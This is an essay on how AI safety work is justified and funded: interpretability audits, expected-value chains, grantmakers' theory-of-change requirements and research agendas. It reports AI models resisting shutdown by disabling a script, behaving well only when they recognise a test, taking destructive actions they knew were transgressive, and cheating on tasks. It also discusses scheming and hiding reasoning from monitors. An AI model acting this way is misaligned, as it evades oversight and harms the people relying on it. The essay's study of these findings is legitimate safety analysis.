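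The team also tries the simplest method first, even if it has nothing to do with interpretability. They had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, disable a script that was supposed to shut it down while it was working on mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They never had to look inside the model. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

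### Interpretability in pre-release audits

The team's favourite success came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The usual alignment tests showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers took the difference in the model's internal activity between one pair of contrasting prompts as a direction representing "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

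Here, working with the model's internals seems to have worked better than the obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests. Models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce such tests. The result still does not quite match Nanda's theory about audits, because the researchers used the internals to repair a behavioural test rather than reading them to find misalignment. Despite years of work, sparse autoencoders did no better than the much simpler direction. Google DeepMind also noted that the direction might itself contain some misaligned concepts and so cause the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though they doubted this.

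By 2026 Anthropic regularly used interpretability in its audits. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that evidence from the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A behavioural test can show the action, but it can't easily show whether the model recognised it as wrong. The answer could affect the remedy, since more examples of forbidden actions may not help a model that already recognises them.

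In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. A reader can't tell from the 43 percent whether the model behaved better or worse than it would have in real use, or by how much.

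An outsider measured such an effect within days using only prompts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, a version of the same model, a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The main comparison used one artificial task, and peralice called the results very tentative. Still, this simple behavioural test measured the direction and size of an effect that the more resource-intensive internal audit had left out. It could not show how often the model suspects a test without being told, which is where the internal audit has an advantage.

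### Judging research by the decisions it changes

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose making such comparisons a field-wide standard. They call interpretability work *actionable* if its insights lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They also judge the work by how precisely researchers describe that decision and how well its effects have been tested. A claim such as "This could inform safety research" would score low on both. Their checklist includes naming an audience and showing that a method beats standard ones such as prompting and *fine-tuning* (training a model a little further on selected examples).

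They found that interpretability research often fell short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough. They also cited a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

Their standard is close to Dafoe's asset-decision model, and it adds the question about decisions that Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet lacked. But research can also change decisions for the worse. Orgad and colleagues count it as a success that the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of AI model. Someone worried about existential risk might consider faster progress in AI harmful, as Segerie originally did. A safety funder therefore has to ask both whether the research changed a decision and whether that decision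 lowered the risk.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the comparison itself. It argues that researchers who work with internals put in a lot of effort and then have to compete on a chosen measure with easier methods that don't use internals. The projects that survive are therefore those that improve the measure, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. For example, some newer tools use one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. These tools might score well even though the descriptions can include things that were never part of that activity.

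*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* raises the related worry that shortcuts only postpone the work of understanding. Anyone can train a deception probe on a few examples, but they can't trust it on a new model without knowing what it detects. The Sonnet audit had this problem too, since the 8 percent figure is meaningful only if the researchers subtracted test awareness and nothing else.

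These objections are strongest when the only test is whether a method beats prompting on some score. Google DeepMind's version is looser and rewards understanding, because a proxy task can be a prediction about the model. For example, researchers who believe that a single internal direction makes a model refuse harmful requests can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and then check. However, the work on Sonnet 4.5 began without a proxy task, when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, is wary of relying on proxy tasks during research. Google DeepMind replied that his team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so most researchers should not expect the same success.

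The comparison should also consider how well the methods work together. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues for keeping interpretability as one safeguard among several, although its problems look no easier than those of behavioural testing. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 of every 100 dangerous models and an internal audit misses 30. The audit does worse on its own, but if the two kinds of miss are unrelated, using both would let only 3 dangerous models through. If the audit misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, all 10 still get through.

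A company could test which case applies to auditing for deception, one of the items on Nanda's list. It could train twenty models, half of them with a hidden aim, and give all twenty to two teams with the same time and budget. Only one team would have access to the models' internals. Before starting, the company would state how many extra detections would justify the cost of internal audits. It would then count the deceptive models that only the team with access found, along with each team's false alarms. If the team with access found no extra deceptive models, the company should stop citing this benefit for models of that kind until the tools improve.

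## Putting numbers on the chain

A company could learn from a trial with twenty models how often internal audits catch what other tests miss. A funder deciding whether to pay for a new audit tool also needs to estimate the chance that the work succeeds, the chance that someone uses the tool if it does, and how much that use would lower the risk. The simplest way to combine these estimates is to multiply them, then subtract any reduction in risk that would have happened anyway.

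### A worked example

Suppose three researchers ask for $2 million to build a test that reveals whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities. (All the numbers here are invented.) The funder gives the test a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, there is a 40 percent chance that the leading companies will run it before each release. Running it would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

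Multiplying these gives 0.024 percentage points, or 240 in a million. But the funder thinks that in half the cases where the project succeeds, another group would have produced an equally good test in time. That leaves 120 in a million, at about $17,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction.

The funder can now vary one input at a time and keep the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Reduction in risk, per million |
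|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test works | 30% | 20% to 50% | 80 to 200 |
| Chance that companies use it | 40% | 10% to 70% | 30 to 210 |
| Cut in risk if they do | 0.2 points | 0.01 to 1 point | 6 to 600 |
| Chance that another group would have supplied it | 50% | 90% to 20% | 24 to 192 |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the result, but the cut in risk adds the most uncertainty because the funder knows least about it. Raising it from its lowest plausible value to its highest multiplies the result by 100, compared with 2.5 for the chance that the test works.

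A range this wide also makes the middle value a poor estimate of the average. If the three values for the cut in risk (0.01, 0.2 and 1) are equally likely, their average is about 0.4 points. The expected reduction is then about 240 in a million, twice the original estimate, and most of it comes from the most optimistic case.

The test could also do harm, for instance if a dangerous model passes it and the company releases a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose that using the test has an 80 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.2 points and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 1 point. The funder's $2 million would then raise the risk by 0.04 points on average. The expected change in risk is zero when the chance of harm is about 17 percent. People who disagree about whether safety research brings deployment forward, as Critch and Christiano did, could easily disagree about whether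 the chance of harm is above or below that figure.

The funder can easily narrow some of these ranges by asking engineers at two companies whether they would run such a test, and what would stop them. Nobody can look up how much the test would cut risk, but the funder may not need that number. If two teams propose rival tests for hidden abilities, the cut in risk is roughly the same for both, so the funder can leave it out when comparing them. The funder does need an estimate of it to compare a test with a proposal on treaty inspections, which is one reason comparisons between whole fields are hard to settle.

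### Chains that look too strong or too weak

People overrate a long chain when they leave out steps. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 35 percent chance. Someone who wrote down only three of the ten would get 73 percent. The worked example may contain this mistake, since "companies use it" leaves out whether executives believe a bad result, whether they hold the model back, and whether engineers can fix the problem.

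The opposite mistake is to break an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply until the event looks nearly impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and although one upset can't prove a 2 percent forecast wrong, Yudkowsky was criticizing the method.

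A forecaster should estimate each probability in a chain as if all the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be above 50 percent. People are also reluctant to write 98 percent even for a step that is almost certain, so each such step they add lowers the total more than it should.

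Multiplying the probabilities of each step as if they were independent can produce a large error. Suppose half of AI companies are careful and half are careless, and a safety tool has to get through four decisions at whichever company builds the most dangerous model. A careful company makes each decision well 90 percent of the time and a careless one 10 percent of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of company it will be gives each decision 50 percent, multiplies, and gets about 6 percent. The correct figure is about 33 percent, because a company that makes the first decision well is probably careful and will probably make the others well too.

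Dependence on a common cause raises the chance that all the steps in a chain succeed, but lowers the chance that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds. Nanda's twenty theories of impact for interpretability looked safer than they were because nearly all of them needed the same reliable tools. An analyst therefore has to know whether the items on a list are steps in one chain or alternative routes to the same goal.

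Yudkowsky also complained that people who multiply stages tend to leave out alternatives. If the companies ignore the test for hidden abilities, a regulator might still adopt it, or a company might hire its inventors, who might build something better there. A low estimate for one chain implies a low estimate for the project only if the other routes are also weak. But people can easily misuse the fallacy to defend a favourite plan that gets a low score, so anyone who claims that the steps are correlated or that other routes exist should have to name the common cause or the route.

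### A questionnaire and a cost model

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote risk as Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. A chemical plant can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In their scheme, alignment research mainly reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Work on institutions and safety culture can reduce all three.

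They did not intend the equation for calculation, and explained that the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. An extended version divides by people's ability to cope with an accident. For a permanent catastrophe that ability is zero, so they concluded that the risk is infinite. Taken literally, this would give every existential hazard the same score, and a funder could not rank them. The equation is more useful for working out which part of a risk a project would affect.

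Their fifteen-question X-Risk Sheet also uses written answers and ticked boxes and produces no total. Some of the boxes correspond roughly to factors in the worked example. Researchers tick one if their findings are fragile, which bears on whether the work will succeed, and another if the approach would greatly reduce a system's general ability or economic value, which bears on whether companies will use it. A whole section covers whether the work would speed up AI in general. No question covers whether another group would have done the same work, although that input alone could change the example's result eightfold.

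The sheet's way of valuing safety rests on an assumption that Hendrycks and Mazeika made for simplicity in the main paper, that a catastrophe is equally likely in every period. Cutting its probability tenfold then makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so the benefits of extra reliability don't fall off steeply. Whether a funder accepts this reasoning can reverse a ranking. Suppose one project cuts the risk per century from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a later one cuts it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The first raises the chance of surviving the next century by 9 percentage points and the second by 0.9, so the first is worth ten times as much by that measure. But the second adds about 90,000 years to civilisation's expected lifetime, ten times the 9,000 or so that the first adds. Those lifetime gains depend on the risk staying at its new level for tens of thousands of years,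 which no research project can guarantee.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published cost-effectiveness models in 2023 for programs that bring people into the field, such as workshops, competitions and student courses. The models estimate how many *quality-adjusted research years* a program adds per million dollars. These are years of safety research weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. The main inputs are the program's cost, the number of participants, and how much research they would do with and without the program. The models don't estimate the final link in the chain, which is how that research changes outcomes.

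A hypothetical course shows which assumptions matter in a model like this. It costs $200,000 and has 50 students, four of whom become safety researchers and do ten years of relevant work each. If two of the four would have done so anyway, the course adds 20 research years, or 100 per million dollars. If three would have, it adds only 10, or 50 per million. The estimate halves if just one more student would have become a researcher without the course, and the organisers can hardly observe whether that is the case.

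Counting research years leaves out the input with the widest range in the worked example, but the relevance weights bring back some of that uncertainty. Critch, who scored robustness at 1 and interpretability at 8 for helpfulness, would presumably weight a year in each field very differently, while Segerie might have given interpretability a lower weight. Two funders with the same attendance records could therefore reach values for a course that differ several-fold. The models are more reliable for comparing programs that send similar people into similar work.

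### How far judges agree

Nearly all these inputs are judgments, so it matters whether another competent person would have supplied similar ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals based on real ones from an Anthropic fellowship. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with two pairs judging each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements with their partner and revised their scores. The study then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

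| Judgments compared (proposals answering the same prompt) | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Two people answering by coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was slightly lower afterward. It may have made people better at knowing when they had good reasons, because agreement rose only where they reported strong confidence. But those cases made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, and the 83 percent figure comes from only about twenty comparisons.

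The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers' scores matched that preference 77 percent of the time. They drew a score for each proposal from people outside the original discussion, often a different person for each. Agreement was 83 percent where one outsider had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs. Both figures describe the clearest cases in the data. Funders probably spend most of their time on harder ones, near the line between acceptance and rejection.

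Baig and colleagues used the recorded discussions to count the reasons people disagreed. About a third of disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, both people finding it confusing, or one of them not knowing about earlier work. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21 percent from different views of importance, tractability and novelty or how to weigh them. More time might remove many of the disagreements in the first group. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that each proposal had received about ten minutes, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Extra reading would help less with the disagreements about facts and weights, which matter most in a theory of impact.

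AI models did not solve the problem. The best one, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored only 48 percent at low reasoning effort. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals were swapped. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

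The models did worse than pairs of researchers, but those researchers had talked the proposals over, a qualification that one of the benchmark's creators accepted in the LessWrong discussion. Nobody could check the 92 preferences against results, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that the researchers shared a view, not that the preferred proposals would reduce risk more.

These results count against fine-grained scores. Confident researchers who had discussed two proposals disagreed about a fifth of the time when one of them saw a gap of two points out of five, so a gap of one point out of ten is probably noise. Critch scored whole fields, and presumably thought about each for longer than ten minutes, so the evidence applies only loosely to his scores. Still, a student should probably treat his 7 for computational social choice and his 8 for accountability as a tie, though the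 difference between an 8 and a 1 at least reflects a definite opinion.

Coarser scales avoid false precision but may not separate the options. The fifth post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, rates research areas with up to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. All four of its alignment areas have three dots for both importance and neglectedness. For tractability, three of them have two dots and the fourth, automated moral philosophy, has one.

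The post's written criticisms distinguish the four areas better than its dots do. One area, power-averseness, involves training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. The post raises the objection that no military would want such a model unless other countries agreed to the same limit. This casts doubt on whether anyone would use the work, which the dots don't rate. A funder could estimate the chance that someone would as a range, perhaps 2 to 40 percent, and then find out what defence officials would need before they accepted such a limit.

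## Asking applicants and job-seekers for a theory of impact

A funder can work out how a project would lower the risk from AI, or ask the applicant to explain it. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, has done both. In an open call for AI governance projects, it asked applicants to explain how their work would help. In a call for technical research, it published its own explanation and asked for projects that fit it.

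### Leaving the argument to the applicant

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance lists theory of change first among its six criteria. Staff wanted to know whether a project had a believable plan for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe. They also asked, "Are the proposed activities to be funded justified by this theory of change?" An applicant could fail this second test by describing a believable route to a treaty and then requesting money for a podcast that plays no part in it.

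The other criteria were track record, strategic judgment, awareness of the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. At the first stage, staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. They suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form, and expected those invited to submit a full proposal to spend another two to six hours on it.

For research projects, Open Philanthropy also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Researchers can apply this test before they start. Suppose someone wants to study whether inspectors could detect secret AI training from a data centre's electricity use. The study passes because negotiators might rely on power records if detection works, and would need another method if it doesn't. It would fail if everyone would do the same thing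 whatever it found.

The requirement was looser for training programs. Open Philanthropy expected a successful proposal to have a solid track record, a compelling case that the program would help reduce catastrophic risk, or both, so an established fellowship could apparently rely on its record.

In October 2024, staff raised their standard for applications because they had received so many strong ones. The wording of the criteria stayed the same after the organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving, until its *Request for Proposals* closed on 25 January 2026. By then, the organisation wanted its staff to spend more of their time finding and filling critical gaps themselves.

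Theory of change is again the first factor in *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a smaller grantmaker. The fund's managers say they are most excited by applicants who have a clear one, but they are "still willing to fund projects" with a vaguer case if they think the work is good enough. One manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others add their scores, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. An application can therefore pass even if one manager finds its theory unconvincing and gives it a 0, provided two others give it a 5.

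### One grant from application to rationale

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, used to publish unusually frank reasons for its decisions. Its *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. One was $80,000 for David Manheim, a researcher with a doctorate in public policy, to build "understanding of the structure of risks from AI to inform prioritization".

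Manheim applied on behalf of a group from several institutions, one of which had declined to pay for a second year. The group planned to refine a model of the uncertainties behind different AI risks, then ask safety experts about those uncertainties and how they fit together, and publish the answers with an interactive version of the model. Manheim argued that a catalogue of the uncertainties would be valuable, that people outside the group had said so too, and that nobody else was making one. In the application, Manheim named AI safety researchers and academics as the readers but did not name a decision that any of them would make differently.

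Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote the rationale, also found the project "quite high-level and vague", and was especially hesitant about unfocused proposals for such a large team. He still recommended the grant, and his best guess was that it would give several promising researchers more time to think fairly freely about AI risk. He had written of an earlier grant to Manheim that he was not excited about the specific project but trusted Manheim's sense of which projects were worth doing. He based that trust on Manheim's record of finding important ideas, his forecasting skill and his habit of reasoning in public.

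Habryka's grant was mainly for people, which is close to Dafoe's field-building model. He did not make it because of Manheim's written theory of impact, which had argued mainly for a product.

Other rationales in the report follow the same pattern. The Legal Priorities Project received $135,000 for academic legal research that might later influence policymakers. Daniel Eth, who assessed the grant, was "not completely sold" on this theory because he doubted that principled academic arguments often cause governments to adopt policies. He thought it plausible enough to try, and expected to learn about the whole approach from the project's progress. Evan Hubinger found John Wentworth's alignment research exciting, but would have funded it even if he hadn't, because he wanted to give researchers who had done good work "a sort of tenure".

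The published reasons cover only successful applications, and grantees saw them before publication. They show that some applications succeeded despite a weak theory of change, but not how often a weak theory led to rejection.

The managers also had little time to examine anyone's reasoning. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023), one manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is about eleven hours per grant, even if rejections took no time. Linch, another manager, said that several organisations' one-sentence pitches all sounded plausible enough, and that the details of the project, the researchers and the leadership also mattered. A short theory of change is probably more useful for ruling out irrelevant work than for ranking the rest.

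### Letting the funder argue it once

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research offered roughly $40 million over five months. The funder supplied the threat models. In the first, companies widely deploy AI agents of roughly human ability that have accidentally acquired goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI far exceeds human ability, and safety methods that depend on AI being unable to outwit people stop working.

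Staff then listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as subject to a high bar. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. They did not have to defend the threat models, but the funder warned that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations."

A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), shows how a theory of impact can become a technical requirement. One favoured research area was finding inputs that make a language model break its developers' rules. Cases in which a model gets confused or makes things up are easy to collect, but staff excluded them because they expected such failures to fade as models became more capable. They wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a goal that its developers had tried to forbid. An applicant could meet this requirement without having thought about human extinction, and the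 work would still bear on the danger that worried the funder.

The bar was high in three areas: designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Applicants proposing a new alignment approach had to be clear about how it would avoid or mitigate scheming.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, went further in *Research Grants 2025*: "Please only submit proposals for work on the listed areas." It did invite suggestions for future rounds. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders in a call for work on the safety of many interacting agents. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists "Research Agenda Fit" as its first criterion. Reviewers judge a project's impact assuming it succeeds, and an advance in relevant scientific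 understanding is enough. They also ask whether commercial interests would be unlikely to solve the problem, a question that was not on Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet.

### What each design selects for

A funder that asks applicants to explain how their project would have an impact can discover ideas that its own staff would not have listed. It also learns how applicants think about strategy, which matters if they will have to change plans halfway through. But the requirement favours people who already know what the funder believes and how much explanation it expects. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, an applicant describes getting a grant with a theory of change that merely asserted the project would improve thinking in the effective altruism community. The post treats this as a reward for cultural knowledge, because someone new to the community might not know that one line could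 be enough.

The same post describes pressure in the other direction. While applying for money to review the literature on stimulants, the applicant felt that the form led them to "create a grand narrative" in which the review would grow into a protocol for personal drug trials. The applicant did not want to develop that protocol and removed it from the application before submitting. The post attributes this pressure more to questions about expansion than to the question about impact.

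Short application forms make the explanation harder to judge. In July 2026, David Reinstein asked how much of their theory of change applicants to Coefficient Giving's *RFP* (2026) for global health work had to fit into 2,000 characters. That is around 300 words, which is enough to list the steps in a chain but not to give evidence for each.

When the funder argues the path, applicants compete mainly on technical skill. That suits a machine learning professor who has never read a forum post about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy explicitly encouraged people who had barely thought about its topics. The drawback is that any mistake in the funder's reasoning affects every grant. Suppose a funder pays for twenty projects. If the applicants' theories are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of being right, about six will be right, and the chance that none is right is less than one in a thousand.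 If all twenty rest on the funder's own theory, which has a 50 percent chance of being right, the average rises to ten, but half the time every project fails. (The numbers are invented, and real applicants are less independent than this because they tend to read the same writers.)

Open Philanthropy reduced this danger by using two threat models and accepting some work outside its list. It also admitted the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and did not claim these were objectively the most important.

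Neither design helps if nobody applies. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) wrote on behalf of Coefficient Giving that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. One example was developing and advocating better specifications of how models should behave. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted to do far more "active" grantmaking, which includes headhunting people to start the missing projects. Its later call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, offers seed funding of $2 million to $20 million and larger sums for expansion.

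Here the funder chooses the problem, and often the person too, so its own theory of impact matters most. It also needs staff who can produce one. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually go unspent. Funders often explain themselves publicly in less detail than they ask of applicants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a "thesis" for each fund, but those for Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund describe how they give (openly and quickly, or in small sums to individuals), not how the grants would lower the risk.

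### Careers and training

People choosing a job face a less demanding version of the question. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has long encouraged readers to compare options by how pressing the problem is, how much the role would help and how well it suits them. A person's theory of impact can also include years of preparation, which a project's usually does not.

From about 2018 to 2021, advisers and funders were comfortable with long preparation. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe suggested matching people to problems that suited them. Adam Gleave assessed several doctoral students for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021. He had advised prospective students to prioritize a program's quality over the chance to work on topics they considered important. He thought students could reasonably build skills first, provided they later moved to work that mattered directly.

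Gleave quantified this for one anonymous student at Oxford, who received about $42,000 for expenses such as office equipment and a cleaner. He estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, which works out to $50 to $200 an hour. He was very willing to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time but leaned against paying $200. None of the student's work so far had aimed directly at improving the long-term future. Gleave gave a 25 percent chance that the student would not change direction within three years, in which case Gleave would regret the grant. His reasoning is a theory of impact for the student's career that someone could check after three years.

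By 2025 the advice had become more urgent. That year 80,000 Hours announced it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and Coefficient Giving was looking for founders to fill particular gaps. A five-year doctorate begun in 2027 would end in 2032, so it is a poor plan for anyone who expects the most important decisions to come before then. Some funders still pay for preparation. An opportunities board for effective altruists has a standard field called "Routes to impact", which for *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* includes building skills and meeting peers. The listing for the governance call, *Request for Proposals*, adds "Direct high impact on an important cause". These labels help people search, but like a logic model, they leave out the reasons one step should lead to the next.

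Training programs can let newcomers put off forming their own theory of impact. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and a fellow probably adopts much of the mentor's view about which work matters, much as an applicant to the $40 million call could adopt the funder's. Fellows face the question of impact again when the fellowship ends. In 2023, the managers in Linch's discussion attributed part of the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money to the many MATS participants who wanted to continue their research.

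One MATS stream, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, now trains people to judge other people's theories of impact. Its fellows help investigate grants, plan new organisations and shape future calls for proposals, on a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Which tasks they work on depends partly on how good their strategic thinking is.

### When AI systems can do the listed work

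Applicants and job-seekers now have to consider whether an AI system could do the research instead. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy expected that human-level AI systems would be able to do AI research.

Some safety work is probably easier to automate than the rest. If people have already identified a failure and can measure it, an AI agent can try many fixes and keep whichever scores best. A funder that publishes a precise list of problems, with clear rules for what counts as progress, may be describing the work AI will do most cheaply. Gleave's price for an hour of a junior researcher's time would need revising if an agent could run the same experiments for a few dollars. A funder might do better to ask applicants what they would add if they had such agents, such as finding a failure nobody has measured or getting a company to adopt a fix. Baig and colleagues'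 results suggest that people also keep a modest advantage in choosing between proposals.

A written theory of change is also weaker evidence about its author now that a language model can easily produce a fluent account of how a project would lead to a safer world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call, for example, lets applicants use AI to draft their proposals if they take responsibility for the contents. Funders can learn more by talking to applicants, as Coefficient Giving did in the later stages of its governance call, and asking which step of their theory they would abandon first.

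### Seventy theories of change in one list

Newcomers who want to compare research agendas can consult the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, an annual survey by Arb Research that Coefficient Giving funded. The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas and links to some 800 papers and posts. Its standard entry has a field for the theory of change, which is used for agendas as different as monitoring a model's written reasoning and developing a mathematical theory of agents. Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry and asked 50 safety researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew. The review is good evidence that readers now expect a stated theory of change, but weaker evidence that researchers use these theories to plan, since Arb's team wrote the entries.

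The entries vary a lot in quality. The entry for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which supervisors read a model's step-by-step reasoning, is fairly precise, but the one for steering, in which engineers adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, is imprecise. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) fills the field with a dozen assumptions, such as that alignment is a superficial feature of a model, and ends with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent."

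| | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Human or AI supervisors | Nobody named |
| What they do | Read the model's reasoning | No action given |
| Why it helps | They catch misbehaviour before it leads to a harmful output | No reason given |
| What has to be true | The reasoning is faithful, and training does not teach the model to obscure it | A dozen general assumptions about AI |

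Researchers can test the conditions that monitoring depends on. If training against a monitor makes a model hide its reasoning, the theory is in doubt. Even this entry is incomplete, because it leaves out who would decide to run the monitor and what they would do after an alarm.

The assumptions about steering would be useful as a supplement, since they indicate how easy alignment would have to be for such methods to suffice. On their own, they could justify almost anything. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) has the same text for a different method, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training. The summary at the top of that entry gives a better theory, which is that a model that misbehaves without being asked may become more inclined towards all bad behaviour, and that the request prevents this. Someone could check that by training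 two copies of a model, one with the request and one without, and comparing their behaviour afterward.

A more precise theory of impact does not always attract more people, as interpretability research shows. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) names specific tools, such as probes, and problems, such as hidden goals, and estimates that 30 to 60 people work on them full time. The review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for the more ambitious approach that Nanda's team had just abandoned as its main goal.

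The same dozen assumptions are also the general theory of change for "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models until their outputs improve. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work, mostly in AI companies. Those companies would presumably employ them anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions.

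## What impact requirements changed at other science funders

AI safety has little systematic evidence on whether asking for a theory of impact improves research. Public science funders and a large machine learning conference have imposed similar requirements on thousands of researchers, and several groups have studied the results. Most of these groups examined what the researchers wrote, which is much easier to measure than whether the research improved.

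### Forms for grant applicants

In 2009 the UK research councils, which award government research grants, began asking applicants for a two-page plan called Pathways to Impact. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants used it to explain how they would engage with people outside academia and bring about change there. In a separate summary of up to 4,000 characters, they described who would benefit and how. Applicants who expected no impact still had to complete the plan and "fully justify the reasons", according to guidance from Ulster University. Bournemouth University's *RCUK pathways to impact* (2015) told staff that an acceptable statement was a condition of funding from April 2015.

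Under these rules, it was probably easier to invent a use for a project than to defend having none. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia, about how they wrote impact statements. Interviewees described embellishing impact claims as normal, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'regularly lie to get research grants'* (2016). ScienceAlert's *Academics admit having to embellish possible impact of research to get grants* quotes a UK professor on such a claim: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

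Fifty people at two universities are too few to show how common exaggeration was. But some of them had also reviewed these statements, so at least some reviewers knew how applicants wrote them.

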